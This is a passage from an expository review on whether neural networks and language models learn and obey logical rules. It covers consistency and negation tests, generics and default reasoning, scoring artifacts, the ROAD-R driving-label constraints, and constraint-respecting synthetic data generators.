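Rewarding correct answers can teach a procedure too. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on systems of arithmetic equations, again with no reward for the method. The results depended heavily on the choice of training examples. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the hardest level, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. It solved 96.2% after training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on levels 1 to 10 alone. In a simpler version of the task, 98 of 100 correct solutions used the same efficient method of tracing the variables back from the question and then calculating forwards.

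### Experiments on learning formal logic

Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks can learn logical operators from examples. They trained small networks on 800,000 formulas with up to five variables and the operators NOT, AND, OR, XOR (one but not both) and IFF (both or neither). The networks had to find values for the variables that make a formula true. For "not a, and (b or c)", one solution is to make a false and b true. The training data gave one solution for each formula and did not define the operators.

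A standard transformer gave a valid solution for 94% of new formulas, about the same as for its training formulas, so it had not simply memorised the training set. Two other kinds of network scored 87% and 90%. The task is fairly easy, since on average half of all complete assignments of true and false satisfy a formula.

Langedijk and colleagues then trained new networks on data after removing one combination of symbols. For instance, they removed every case of NOT directly before OR by rewriting "not (a or b)" as the equivalent "not a, and not b". They tested each network on short formulas containing the missing combination, where random guessing would score about 26%. The recurrent version in the table reads the formula one symbol at a time.

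| Combination missing from training | Standard transformer | Recurrent version |
|---|---|---|
| NOT applied to OR | 18% | 25% |
| NOT applied to AND | 35% | 70% |
| NOT applied to XOR | 25% | 71% |
| NOT applied to the variable b | 98% | 98% |
| AND with NOT in its first part | 100% | 81% |
| AND with XOR in one part | 97% | 92% |
| IFF with NOT in one part | 98% | 96% |

The transformer could negate b after seeing only the other four variables negated, as shared weights should allow. But it could not negate an operator unless it had seen that operator negated. In many of the failures, its answer was correct for the formula without the NOT.

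These results only partly support the view. With the full training set, every network scored at least 97% on the short formulas, so ordinary examples were enough when they covered the combinations in the test. But the transformer trained without examples of NOT applied to OR failed 82% of the formulas with that combination, while scoring at least 99% on the other patterns. A limit on its error rate based on those other patterns would have been far too low.

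In an earlier study, *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) found similar gaps with English sentences. They tested whether language models could tell if all the sentences in a set could be true together. For example, "every artist is a beekeeper", "every beekeeper is a carpenter", "no carpenter is a dentist" and "some artist is a dentist" cannot all be true. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 60,000 sets of 15 to 30 sentences for each of five simple grammars, then tested them on sets with different nouns and verbs. About half of the sets were contradictory. Average accuracy ranged from 74% to 94%, depending on the grammar.

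Schlegel and colleagues then sorted the contradictory sets by the length of the proof that a conventional program found. Models trained on mostly short proofs did about 25 percentage points worse on proofs of at least 42 lines than on proofs of at most 12. The difficulty of long proofs could explain that gap, but not the results of models trained on contradictions with long proofs. In four of the five grammars, those models recognised 94% to 100% of the contradictions with the longest proofs and only 33% to 68% of those with short ones. A system that had learned the logic should do better on short proofs. Schlegel and colleagues compare the models to a bad student who learns the proofs instead of the principles behind them.

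Some of these failures have causes that engineers can remove without adding a constraint loss. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to write out deductions such as "A; if A then B; so B". The networks solved new problems with familiar symbols but failed on problems with symbols absent from training. The researchers found two causes. During training, the networks learned never to output the unused symbols, and the lists of numbers representing those symbols became nearly identical, so the networks could hardly tell them apart. Keeping these numbers fixed during training let the networks handle new symbols. Adding a mechanism for copying symbols from the problem and training on a wider range of symbols each improved the results further.

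More data of the same kind may not be enough to reduce violations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that the accuracy of image networks fell by 27% to 95% on combinations of features left out of training. Adding more images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but adding a wider range of combinations helped. The case for expecting violations to shrink is therefore strongest when training data becomes more varied as well as larger.

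### What the view predicts

If violations are ordinary errors, they should become rarer as models become more accurate, grow larger, and learn to reason before answering. Their rate should also stay below k × e when e comes from an ordinary accuracy test. Some early results fit the first prediction. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that both size and written reasoning made Qwen3 models more accurate and more consistent across rewordings, though many conflicts remained. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors that vary when a model answers the same question repeatedly "markedly decrease as models scale up", while errors that a model repeats every time do not, so consistency can improve faster than accuracy.

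Violations need not decline steadily as models improve. A model that answers "yes" to everything may be wrong half the time, but it never gives different answers to two versions of a question. If it improves to 70% accuracy and its errors on the two versions are independent, its answers will differ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. At 95% accuracy, they will differ 9.5% of the time. This may help explain why *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that more accurate models were less consistent among small models but more consistent among large ones.

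When a task has many constraints, a low or moderate violation rate on each one can produce a much higher failure rate on whole cases. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested models on judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, with ten constraints per trial. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 98.88% of the individual constraints. If its violations were independent, it would satisfy all ten in 0.9888¹⁰ = 89.35% of trials, and it actually did so in 88.99%. Qwen3 32B satisfied 80.83% of the constraints but all ten in only 8.8% of trials, somewhat below the 11.9% that independence implies.

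The argument doesn't extend to questions without correct answers, such as which of two outcomes a model prefers, because there is no error rate to limit the contradictions. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found that, with reasoning on for both models, GPT-5.4-mini had more coherent preferences than the larger GPT-5.4 (74.3% versus 58.6%). *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), which compares repeated answers to the same question, describes the effect of capability on coherence as still in dispute.

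## The view that many recorded violations are faults of the test

A tester records a violation after deciding that two answers cannot both be true, and that decision can be wrong. The rule may have exceptions, the second question may not mean what the tester intended, or the scoring program may misread a reply. Critics of these tests add that a language model may have no beliefs for its answers to contradict, and that people fail similar tests.

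### Conclusions that people refuse to draw

Suppose that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. In formal logic, "P or Q" and "not Q" together entail P, so it follows that Anne is in Stockholm. Anyone who knows where Stockholm is will reject that conclusion, but the rule is sound. Given the geography, the two premises contradict each other, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement, including "Anne is in Peru".

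Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, generated 12,800 cases of this sort from two logical rules. They matched each rulebreaker with an ordinary case that differs only in the country or category, such as "either in Stockholm or somewhere in Germany", where the conclusion makes sense. They asked seven models whether the conclusion followed, using ten wordings of the question. They mark a model as correct if it accepts the ordinary conclusions and rejects the rulebreakers, as people tend to, although both kinds of conclusion are valid in formal logic. The last two columns of the table average over both kinds of case.

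| Model | Accepts ordinary conclusions | Accepts rulebreakers | Score by formal logic | Score by human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 93% | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 85% | 92% | 58% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86% | 26% | 56% | 80% |

Changing the standard reverses the ranking. A test based on formal logic would record many violations for Llama-3-8B, and most of them would be refusals that people also make.

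But the study gives only limited support to the view that recorded violations are spurious, because most of the models made the opposite mistake of applying the rule too rigidly. Even that verdict is disputable, since one of the ten wordings was "Do the Premises entail the Conclusion?", and a logician would answer yes. When Chan and colleagues presented the second premise as a fact and asked whether the conclusion was correct given common sense, GPT-4o rejected 32% of the rulebreakers instead of 15%. The human standard comes from three earlier experiments with 28, 80 and 41 participants, who saw similar examples but not the ones in this study. The excuse also applies only to premises that conflict with each other, not to a model's answers that an albatross both is and is not an organism.

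### Rules that survive exceptions

Linguists call sentences such as "birds fly" generics. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins can't fly, so it doesn't mean "all birds fly". Generics aren't simply claims about most members of a group either. "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false although most Canadians are, and "ducks lay eggs" is true although male ducks don't.

Reasoning with generics follows different rules from deduction. In deduction, a new premise never removes a conclusion. Default reasoning draws a conclusion from what is typical and withdraws it if the case proves to be an exception:

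1. Birds fly, and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety presumably flies.
2. Tweety turns out to be a penguin, and penguins don't fly. The narrower generalisation takes priority, so Tweety presumably doesn't fly.
3. Sometimes neither generalisation is narrower. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon was both. No conclusion follows about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

A model that produced "Tweety flies" at the first step and "Tweety doesn't fly" at the second would have reasoned well, but a checker that allowed only deduction would record a contradiction.

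Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of this kind and graded the answers against expert opinion. On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and GPT-4 scored 93.5%, while seven models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Asking for written reasoning lowered accuracy for many of the better models. Those that had scored above 75% dropped by an average of 11 percentage points, partly because exceptions were treated as counterexamples in the written steps.

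So some models can handle exceptions, and a test that ignores exceptions will misjudge them. But Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked whether the conclusion followed *deductively*. It does not follow deductively from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" that Chuck is cute, so the correct answer is no. The 28 models averaged 25% on such questions. When the premise was "all cats are cute", which makes the correct answer yes, they averaged 75%. The models evidently said yes about three quarters of the time in both cases. Many may read a generic as a universal rule, or may tend to say yes. If a model does take "birds fly" to mean that all birds fly, it really does contradict itself when it denies that penguins fly.

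Exceptions do not account for every violation that involves a generic statement. Macaw's denial that a magpie has wings is a violation even under default reasoning, because magpies are not an exception to "a bird has wings".

### Questions and scoring that create conflicts

Some tests pair statements that are not opposites. *CAPE* (2025), a personality test for language models, treats "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say" as logically inconsistent and marks a model wrong unless its two ratings fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. A cautious person who usually believes what others say could mildly agree with both.

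The answer format can also create a conflict. If a tester permits only "yes" or "no", a model cannot reply "usually", which is often the best answer to a question about a generic. Some models also favour one of the two words. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) paired statements about images with their negations and counted how often a model gave both the same label. Guessing would give a rate of 50%. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B had a rate of 100% on all three tests because it gave the same label whatever the image showed. That is a serious fault, but it is not evidence of how the model understands "not". GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted themselves less than 10% of the time on the same tests, so the format does not produce a high rate in every model.

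Scoring programs also add errors. Some search the reply for an exact phrase, and others compare the probabilities of the answer options instead of checking a reply. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates and scored the replies in two ways. With conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

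Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording may be more a fault of evaluation than of models. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy, but average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as in Jang and colleagues' ten yes-or-no examples. Hua and colleagues' data also include a better measure of consistency. Human annotators checked replies to 50 questions from each of six datasets, and for 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the reply was correct. The figure was 14% for Gemma-2 on the science questions where its accuracy had barely moved. Better scoring removed most of the apparent instability in accuracy, but many real changes in answers remained.

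### Random variation

A language model usually chooses each next word at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0 the model should always pick the most probable word, but the output of commercial services can vary even then. Two answers may therefore conflict only because the output varies from one run to the next.

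How much random variation matters depends on the question and the model. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) had models choose between two options in questions about invented words. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on 32% of items in one experiment and 36% in another, where random choice would do so on 25%. On 77 questions from an American law school admission test, GPT-5 gave five identical answers out of five 97.4% of the time, according to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026). A small model did so on 22% of the questions. Random variation could explain many conflicts in weak models or on questions with no clear answer, but few of those in a strong model on clear questions.

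Rewording an instruction can change a model's output much more than repeating the same request. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that score a robot's progress on a task from images. The average standard deviation of the scores was 0.09 across ten identical requests and 0.52 when the instruction was reworded.

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, looked for random variation in an explicitly logical test. They showed models a problem with several possible answers and asked which were correct and, separately, which were incorrect. In one example, GPT-4 chose C as correct, then listed C, D and E as incorrect. The inconsistency score is 0 if the two replies imply the same set of correct answers and 100 if the sets have nothing in common. GPT-4 averaged 40 across three datasets and Llama-3-8B averaged 80.

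Over five runs, each model's score varied by less than one point, which Ahn and Yin take as evidence of a systematic fault. This is weak evidence, because an average over thousands of problems would be stable even if chance decided which problems produced a conflict. Their better evidence is that Llama-3 and Falcon varied little when asked the same question repeatedly, yet had some of the highest inconsistency scores.

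GPT-4 contradicted itself by putting C on both lists, but part of the score may still come from the test. The test treats any option missing from the "incorrect" list as one the model considers correct. If GPT-4 had listed only D and E as incorrect, it would have scored 50 for inconsistency without ever calling C incorrect. Adding a sentence explaining what "incorrect options" meant lowered GPT-4's score, which suggests that the wording caused some of the conflicts.

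### Whether a model has beliefs to contradict

A person who asserts both a statement and its denial seems to hold contradictory beliefs. This may not be true of a language model, because it produces a likely continuation of a particular text, and the right continuation for one text may be wrong for another, as in Dragonevskiy's example of formal and casual writers. On this account, two conflicting outputs are like two characters in a novel who disagree, and do not amount to a contradiction.

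Philosophers dispute whether models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that an internal state can represent the world without being a belief. If models have no beliefs, the norm that beliefs should be coherent does not apply to them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats coherence as a condition for attributing beliefs, an idea it traces to the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) defines belief by behaviour, so that a model believes a statement if it consistently outputs that statement, or others that fit with it, when asked directly.

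Under these definitions, a model that affirms a statement in one wording and denies it in another does not count as believing either the statement or its negation. The more often it contradicts itself this way, the fewer contradictory beliefs it can have, even though its answers are no less inconsistent.

Evidence also suggests that strong models have something stable behind their answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used 16 prompts that asked for different kinds of answers and decisions about the same cases. For the most capable models, a single hidden value for each case was enough to reconstruct the behaviour across all 16 prompts, scoring above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tests covered a narrow set of decision problems, but the results count against the claim that models' answers depend entirely on context.

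A violation, as defined here, is a set of outputs, so it exists whether or not the model believes anything. Ahn and Yin mention automated grading, peer review and legal analysis as areas where violations matter. If one lawyer asks whether a contract is valid, a colleague asks whether it is invalid, and the model says yes to both, one of them has received wrong advice.

### People are inconsistent too

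*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people also break the rules of probability, and that their estimates vary when they answer the same question again. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models the same short problems about everyday events. People answered 71% correctly, compared with 61% for gemma-4-12b, 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1.

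Changing a single word in a problem could change the answers. One problem says that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, then asks whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, and 79% of people chose it. When the problem said stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. Gemma-4-12b was even more sensitive to such changes. Carelessness does not explain the human errors, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again.

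Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. The answers to the stew problem also have a simpler explanation. People heat stew on stoves, so a reader may reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat this one. When more than 99% of people give an answer marked wrong, it is reasonable to suspect the answer key first.

The human results help show which items are hard or unclear, but contradictory outputs are still contradictory even if people also make mistakes. Human fallibility is also a weaker excuse for the strongest models, which made far fewer errors than people on these problems. The study measured accuracy, so it cannot show whether people or models contradict themselves more often.

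### What a fair test needs

A consistency test first needs items that careful readers understand in the same way, with labels that someone has checked. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) test whether language models that grade other models' work give the same verdict when the instructions are reworded. They had to withdraw an earlier version of the test because one template reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which inflated the disagreement for every model. The new version automatically checks that both wordings call for the same set of answers, with the same meanings. These checks cannot prove that two instructions call for the same judgement, and no independent reader has confirmed that the 40 pairs of instructions do. People should therefore answer the items too, so that the tester can remove those on which careful readers disagree.

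The tester should then put each question to the model several times. Bellibatlu and colleagues presented each item twice in one wording and twice in another, then subtracted the disagreement between identical prompts from the disagreement between wordings. Across 25 models, rewording still reduced agreement by about 6 percentage points when the models judged whether a statement was true and by about 16 points when they rated a summary from 1 to 5, so random variation does not explain all the changes. The subtraction becomes unreliable when a model is very unstable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated only 67% of its ratings under identical prompts, which left less agreement for a new wording to disrupt.

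A test of a logical rule also needs a control rewording, which changes the words but not the logic. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the second figure, the first would look like bias. In another experiment, with two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects were larger than random variation, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when compared with the effect of a paraphrase. The control should alter about as many words as the change under study, because paraphrases that altered more words changed more answers.

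Tests that use more wordings of each question also tend to record more violations. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that the share of questions with a single consistent answer fell with every paraphrase added. If each rewording independently had a 5% chance of changing the answer, five rewordings would expose a conflict in about 23% of questions. Violation rates from two tests are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same number of wordings per question.

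Suppose a model's answers conflict on 2% of statements when the tester repeats the question, on 7% after a control rewording, and on 19% after negation. Random variation could account for 2 points and general sensitivity to wording for another 5, leaving 12 that suggest a specific difficulty with negation. Those 12 points are the relevant figure for a researcher studying whether the model has learned negation, but the full 19% matters to anyone who relies on its answers.

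## Whether networks learn rules that their training data always obey

A network is most likely to learn a rule from examples when every example obeys it. If accurate networks still often break such rules, that is evidence that ordinary training does not enforce rules.

### Rules for driving videos

ROAD-R, the dataset behind the traffic-light example, consists of 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights and chose labels for each box from a list of 41. The list has 10 kinds of agent (such as "car", "pedestrian" or "traffic light"), 19 actions and 12 locations.

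Giunchiglia and colleagues then wrote rules about which labels can go together. They removed any rule that followed from the others and kept only those that every set of human labels in the dataset obeyed, which left 243. This excluded some rules that are certainly true. For example, nothing can move towards the camera and away from it at the same time, but some boxes had both labels by mistake, so they dropped the rule.

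| Type of rule | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels exclude each other | 214 | Not both red and green |
| One label requires at least one of several others | 27 | Anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist |
| Every box needs at least one label from a list | 2 | Every box has an agent; every box has a location unless it is a traffic light |

Together the rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations, or one in 441,000, so a network that chose labels at random would almost always break a rule.

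Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video networks on the dataset. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which is 100 if, for every label, the network gives its highest scores to the boxes that have that label. The networks scored from 27.6 to 30.8, or from 12.7 to 16.6 when the predicted boxes had to match the human-drawn ones more closely.

More than 90% of predictions broke at least one rule at every threshold tested. The share was lowest at a threshold of 0.1 and reached 99% at 0.9. All six networks labelled some traffic lights both red and green. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe the same experiment in *Machine Learning with Requirements* but give the minimum as 89%.

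More accurate networks were not more consistent. RCGRU had higher precision than C2D (30.8 versus 27.6) but broke rules more often. This is only weak evidence against the view that violations shrink as models improve, because the six networks differ in precision by about three points and all of them make many mistakes. A network's error rate limits how often it can break the rules, but that limit is too loose to matter when single answers are so often wrong. The experiment shows that these networks did not learn the rules from 22 videos, but it doesn't show what a much more accurate network would do.

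### Missing labels and contradictory labels

A box can break the rules by having too few labels as well as by having contradictory ones, like the light that was both red and green. A violation rate above 90% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most boxes had contradictory labels. The table applies the 243 rules to five invented predictions.

| Labels on the box | Rules broken | Reason |
|---|---|---|
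| Car, moving away, outgoing lane | 0 | |
| Traffic light, red, green | 1 | Red excludes green |
| Car, medium vehicle, moving away, outgoing lane | 1 | "Car" excludes "medium vehicle" |
| Car | 2 | No location and no action |
| None | 2 | No agent and no location |

Giunchiglia and colleagues report that most predictions broke roughly two rules. A box with no labels breaks exactly two, and many of the violations may therefore come from missing labels.

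The effect of the threshold supports this inference. Suppose a network gives a box scores of 0.8 for "car", 0.6 for "moving away" and 0.4 for "outgoing lane", three labels that don't contradict each other. At a threshold of 0.3, the box gets all three labels and breaks no rule. At 0.5, it loses its location label and breaks one rule. At 0.7, it has only "car" and breaks two, and at 0.9 it has no labels and still breaks two.

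Raising the threshold can only remove labels, so for a given set of boxes, it cannot increase the number with mutually exclusive labels. Yet the share of predictions that broke a rule rose from just over 90% to 99% as the threshold rose. The increase must come from the 29 rules that require a label to be present.

This does not show how many violations were contradictions at lower thresholds, and Giunchiglia and colleagues do not separate the two kinds. In their example images, all at a threshold of 0.5, every network made both kinds of mistake. Each labelled some box both "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and another box both "left pavement" and "right pavement". Each also left some box without an agent label and some box without a location label.

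If the box contains a car, a missing label is still an error, but it may only reflect the network's uncertainty, as with the earlier detector that did not settle on one of three kinds of road user. If the detector proposes a box around empty road, giving it no labels is correct, even though this breaks two rules.

Some of the exclusion rules are also labelling conventions rather than facts about traffic. Under one rule, a car cannot be an emergency vehicle, even though the dataset's definition of "emergency vehicle" includes police cars. A network that labelled a police car as both would break the rule, but few people would call the description contradictory. Under another, a cyclist cannot brake, because the label "brake" refers to a vehicle's brake lights. A network could have learned these conventions from the examples, so one that breaks them has failed to learn them but has not made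 a logical error.

### Repairing the detector

Giunchiglia and colleagues first tried a constraint loss, which scores how well a network's predictions satisfy each rule from 0 to 1 and penalizes any shortfall from 1. They tried three formulas for the score and three weights for the penalty. The Łukasiewicz formula raised the precision of four of the six networks by about 1 point each, left one unchanged, and lowered the other by 0.3 points. None of the formulas significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule.

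Part of the reason may be that a rule's penalty in the loss can be zero even when the output breaks the rule. For "every box has an agent", the Łukasiewicz formula adds up the scores of the ten agent labels and caps the total at 1. If each label has a score of 0.1, the total is 1 and the penalty is zero, but no label passes a threshold of 0.5. This cannot be the whole explanation, because another formula did not significantly reduce violations either, even though it uses only the highest score and would give the same box a satisfaction of 0.1 and a large penalty.

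The second repair was a constrained output, which removed every violation by design. Its simplest version, minimal correction, looks for the permitted combination that changes the fewest labels. This problem is very hard in the worst case, but a standard solver took only about a millisecond per prediction. Added labels get a score just above the threshold, and removed labels get a score just below it.

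Minimal correction slightly lowered the precision of all six networks, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the main measure. One problem is that it treats all labels as equally reliable. If a light has scores of 0.9 for red and 0.55 for green, removing either label repairs the violation with one change, so minimal correction can remove red even though it is more probable.

Making the smallest correction that satisfies the rules could also introduce errors. For a box with no labels, the smallest correction is to call it a traffic light, because the rules do not require a traffic light to have a location or an action. Calling it a car would take three new labels. If many boxes have no labels, minimal correction will add many false traffic lights, even though the corrected output obeys all 243 rules.

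Giunchiglia and colleagues then gave each change a cost and looked for the cheapest permitted combination. In one version, the cost of changing a label is the network's average precision for that label. In the other, it also depends on the score:

- cost of removing a label = average precision × score
- cost of adding a label = average precision × (1 − score)

If the average precision is 0.5 for both red and green, the penalty for removing red from the light above is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the penalty for removing green is 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. The correction therefore keeps red.

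With these costs, precision was never lower than the original network's and at most 0.2 points higher. The correction tends to change labels that the network already predicts badly, and mistakes on those labels hardly affect an average over all 41. The result therefore shows that an engineer can guarantee that predictions obey the rules without losing measured precision, but not that the corrected labels are usually right.

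Combining both repairs gave the best results, raising RCGRU's score from 30.8 to 31.8 with no violations. The gain may be slightly too high, because Giunchiglia and colleagues report the best result over three penalty weights and nine thresholds, while the original network had only one result.

### Later work on driving images

*ROAD-Waymo* (2024) introduces a larger driving dataset and trains a detector on it with a constraint loss. The loss improved precision, especially for locations, but made training about 2.75 times slower.

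Figures for newer detectors are not always comparable. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) tests a transformer-based detector on ROAD-R and measures the share of frames in which no prediction breaks a rule. This measure is stricter than the share of boxes, because one faulty box fails the whole frame.

Networks can be far more accurate on a narrower task. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) uses part of ROAD-R to train one small network to detect objects and another to choose the car's action. They reached accuracies of 97.2% and 96.3%. If these figures count whole outputs and the correct answers obey the rules, violations can occur in at most 2.8% + 3.7% = 6.5% of cases on similar images, because at least one network must be wrong for a rule to be broken. The study itself examines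 whether small changes to an image could make the networks break rules they had previously satisfied.

Someone still has to write the rules before a constrained output can enforce them. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, asked language models to do it from descriptions in ordinary English. They then put the resulting formulas into a layer that gives forbidden combinations a probability of zero and rescales the rest. For the traffic light with scores of 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green, treated as independent, the layer would work like this:

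| Combination | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 0.48 | 0 |
| Red only | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Green only | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Unlike a correction applied after training, this layer is in place while the network learns.

The language models' formulas were often similar to those of human experts, though their quality depended on how detailed the description was. Mistakes in a formula often had little effect on the final predictions. But Bortolotti and colleagues point out that a rule that is too loose lets some violations through, while one that is too strict prevents the network from ever outputting some combinations that really occur. For example, a rule against red and green together would make it impossible to correctly label a signal with a red disc and a green arrow.

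### Forecasts from separate models

For over 99% of patients in the diabetes example, neural networks at least once forecast a lower risk over a longer period than over a shorter one. This rate is higher than on ROAD-R, but it is weaker evidence about what a single network can learn. Giunchiglia and colleagues based the forecasts on 18 facts about each patient. The patients came from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people, and were at least 40 years old with no history of diabetes.

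The data always obey the rule, but each horizon had its own model. The five-year model was not trained on the six-year labels and shared no weights with the six-year model, so nothing connected their errors. This experiment therefore cannot show whether one network trained on all ten horizons would have learned the rule.

The fault is not specific to neural networks either. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, had a violation rate just as high. Random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees, had a rate of around 20%, like logistic regression. The random forests were the least accurate of the four methods at five years but had the fewest violations.

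Each patient's forecast can drop at any of the nine steps between horizons. If the steps were independent, a 40% chance of a drop at each step would give 99% of patients at least one drop, and a 2.5% chance would give 20% of patients at least one. So the neural networks' forecasts probably dropped repeatedly, but many of the drops may have been tiny. Giunchiglia and colleagues concede that the direct practical effect is probably limited here.

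An engineer can rule out such falls by changing what the model predicts. For example, a single network could predict a non-negative additional risk for each year and add these risks up. The ten-year risk could then never be lower than the nine-year risk, even if both were inaccurate.

### Networks that invent records

Neural networks can also learn from a table of real records and generate new ones. Researchers use generated records when real ones are scarce or too private to share. The generated records should obey the same rules as the real ones. In a hospital table, for instance, a patient's highest haemoglobin level can't be below their lowest.

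*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) tested five generators on six datasets with up to 31 rules each, all inequalities like the one about haemoglobin. In 16 of the 30 combinations of generator and dataset, more than half of the records broke a rule. The share of records that broke a rule ranged from 78% to 99.9% on data from intensive care and from 3% to 11% on data about fraudulent web pages.

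In *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) tested the same five generators with rules that could also contain conditions and alternatives, such as "if a patient smokes any packs per day, the patient is a smoker". They wrote the rules for the cervical cancer and house price data themselves and kept only those that every real record obeyed. The rules for the other datasets already existed.

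| Data | Training records | Rules | Lowest violation rate | Highest violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent web pages | 7,000 | 18 | 7% | 23% |
| Cervical cancer risk | 1,000 | 12 | 17% | 79% |
| Loans | 494,000 | 16 | 7% | 70% |
| Credit lines | 8,000 | 12 | 45% | 81% |
| House prices | 17,000 | 13 | 100% | 100% |

In 13 of the 25 combinations, more than half of the records broke a rule. In five of those, all involving the house price data, every record did.

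The 100% rates probably arise because the house price rules include an equality written as two inequalities. More detailed figures from the same study imply that two of the 13 rules are simple inequalities, and that almost every invented record broke exactly one of the two, which is the pattern such an equality would produce. Suppose the total floor area must equal the area above ground plus the basement. One inequality requires the total to be at least the sum of the parts, and the other requires it to be at most the sum. A record that misses the equality by even one square foot breaks exactly one of them.

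Even if that explanation is right, it doesn't account for all the violations. Depending on the generator, between 20% and 74% of the records broke at least one of the remaining house price rules. One of these rules requires a house in certain postal areas to cost more than $400,000, and a generator can miss that threshold by a large amount.

These results complicate the argument that accuracy limits violations. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2025), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation*, note that a generator that matched the real data perfectly would obey every rule that the data obey. But a very close match may not be enough, because a generator could get every floor area right to within one square foot and still break the equality in every record. The earlier limit works for labels because a label is either right or wrong, whereas a number can be almost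 right and still break an equality.

Violation rates also differed greatly between generators trained on the same data. CTGAN broke the loan rules in 7% of its records and GOGGLE in 70%, so a high rate from one generator does not mean that the rules cannot be learned from examples. More data did not guarantee fewer violations either, since the loan dataset was by far the largest.

Stoian and Giunchiglia also measured how useful the records were, by training classifiers on invented records and testing them on real ones. By this measure, generators that broke more rules were not always worse. Low violation rates and usefulness roughly went together on the cervical cancer data, where TVAE had the lowest violation rate and produced the most useful records. But on the web page data, the two generators with the lowest violation rates produced the least useful records.

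### Correcting each record

Both studies add a layer to the generator that moves any forbidden value to a permitted one. With only one variable, the layer works as follows:

1. Find the values that the rules permit. These may form several separate ranges.
2. If the generated value is permitted, leave it unchanged.
3. Otherwise, replace it with the nearest permitted value.

Suppose the daily dose of a drug must be either 0 or between 5 and 20 milligrams. The later version of the layer leaves a dose of 8 unchanged and lowers 25 to 20. It changes a dose of 2 to 0, because 0 is nearer than 5, and a dose of 3 to 5. The version in the 2024 study could handle upper and lower limits but not a gap like the one between 0 and 5.

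With several variables, the layer corrects one at a time, treating the earlier ones as fixed. It must make sure that the earlier values leave room for the later ones. Suppose a hospital table records the lowest, highest and average haemoglobin levels, and the rules require the average to lie between the other two. If the layer fixed the lowest at 14 and the highest at 12, no average could satisfy the rules. Before training, the method therefore combines the rules to remove the average from them:

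lowest ≤ average and average ≤ highest, so lowest ≤ highest.

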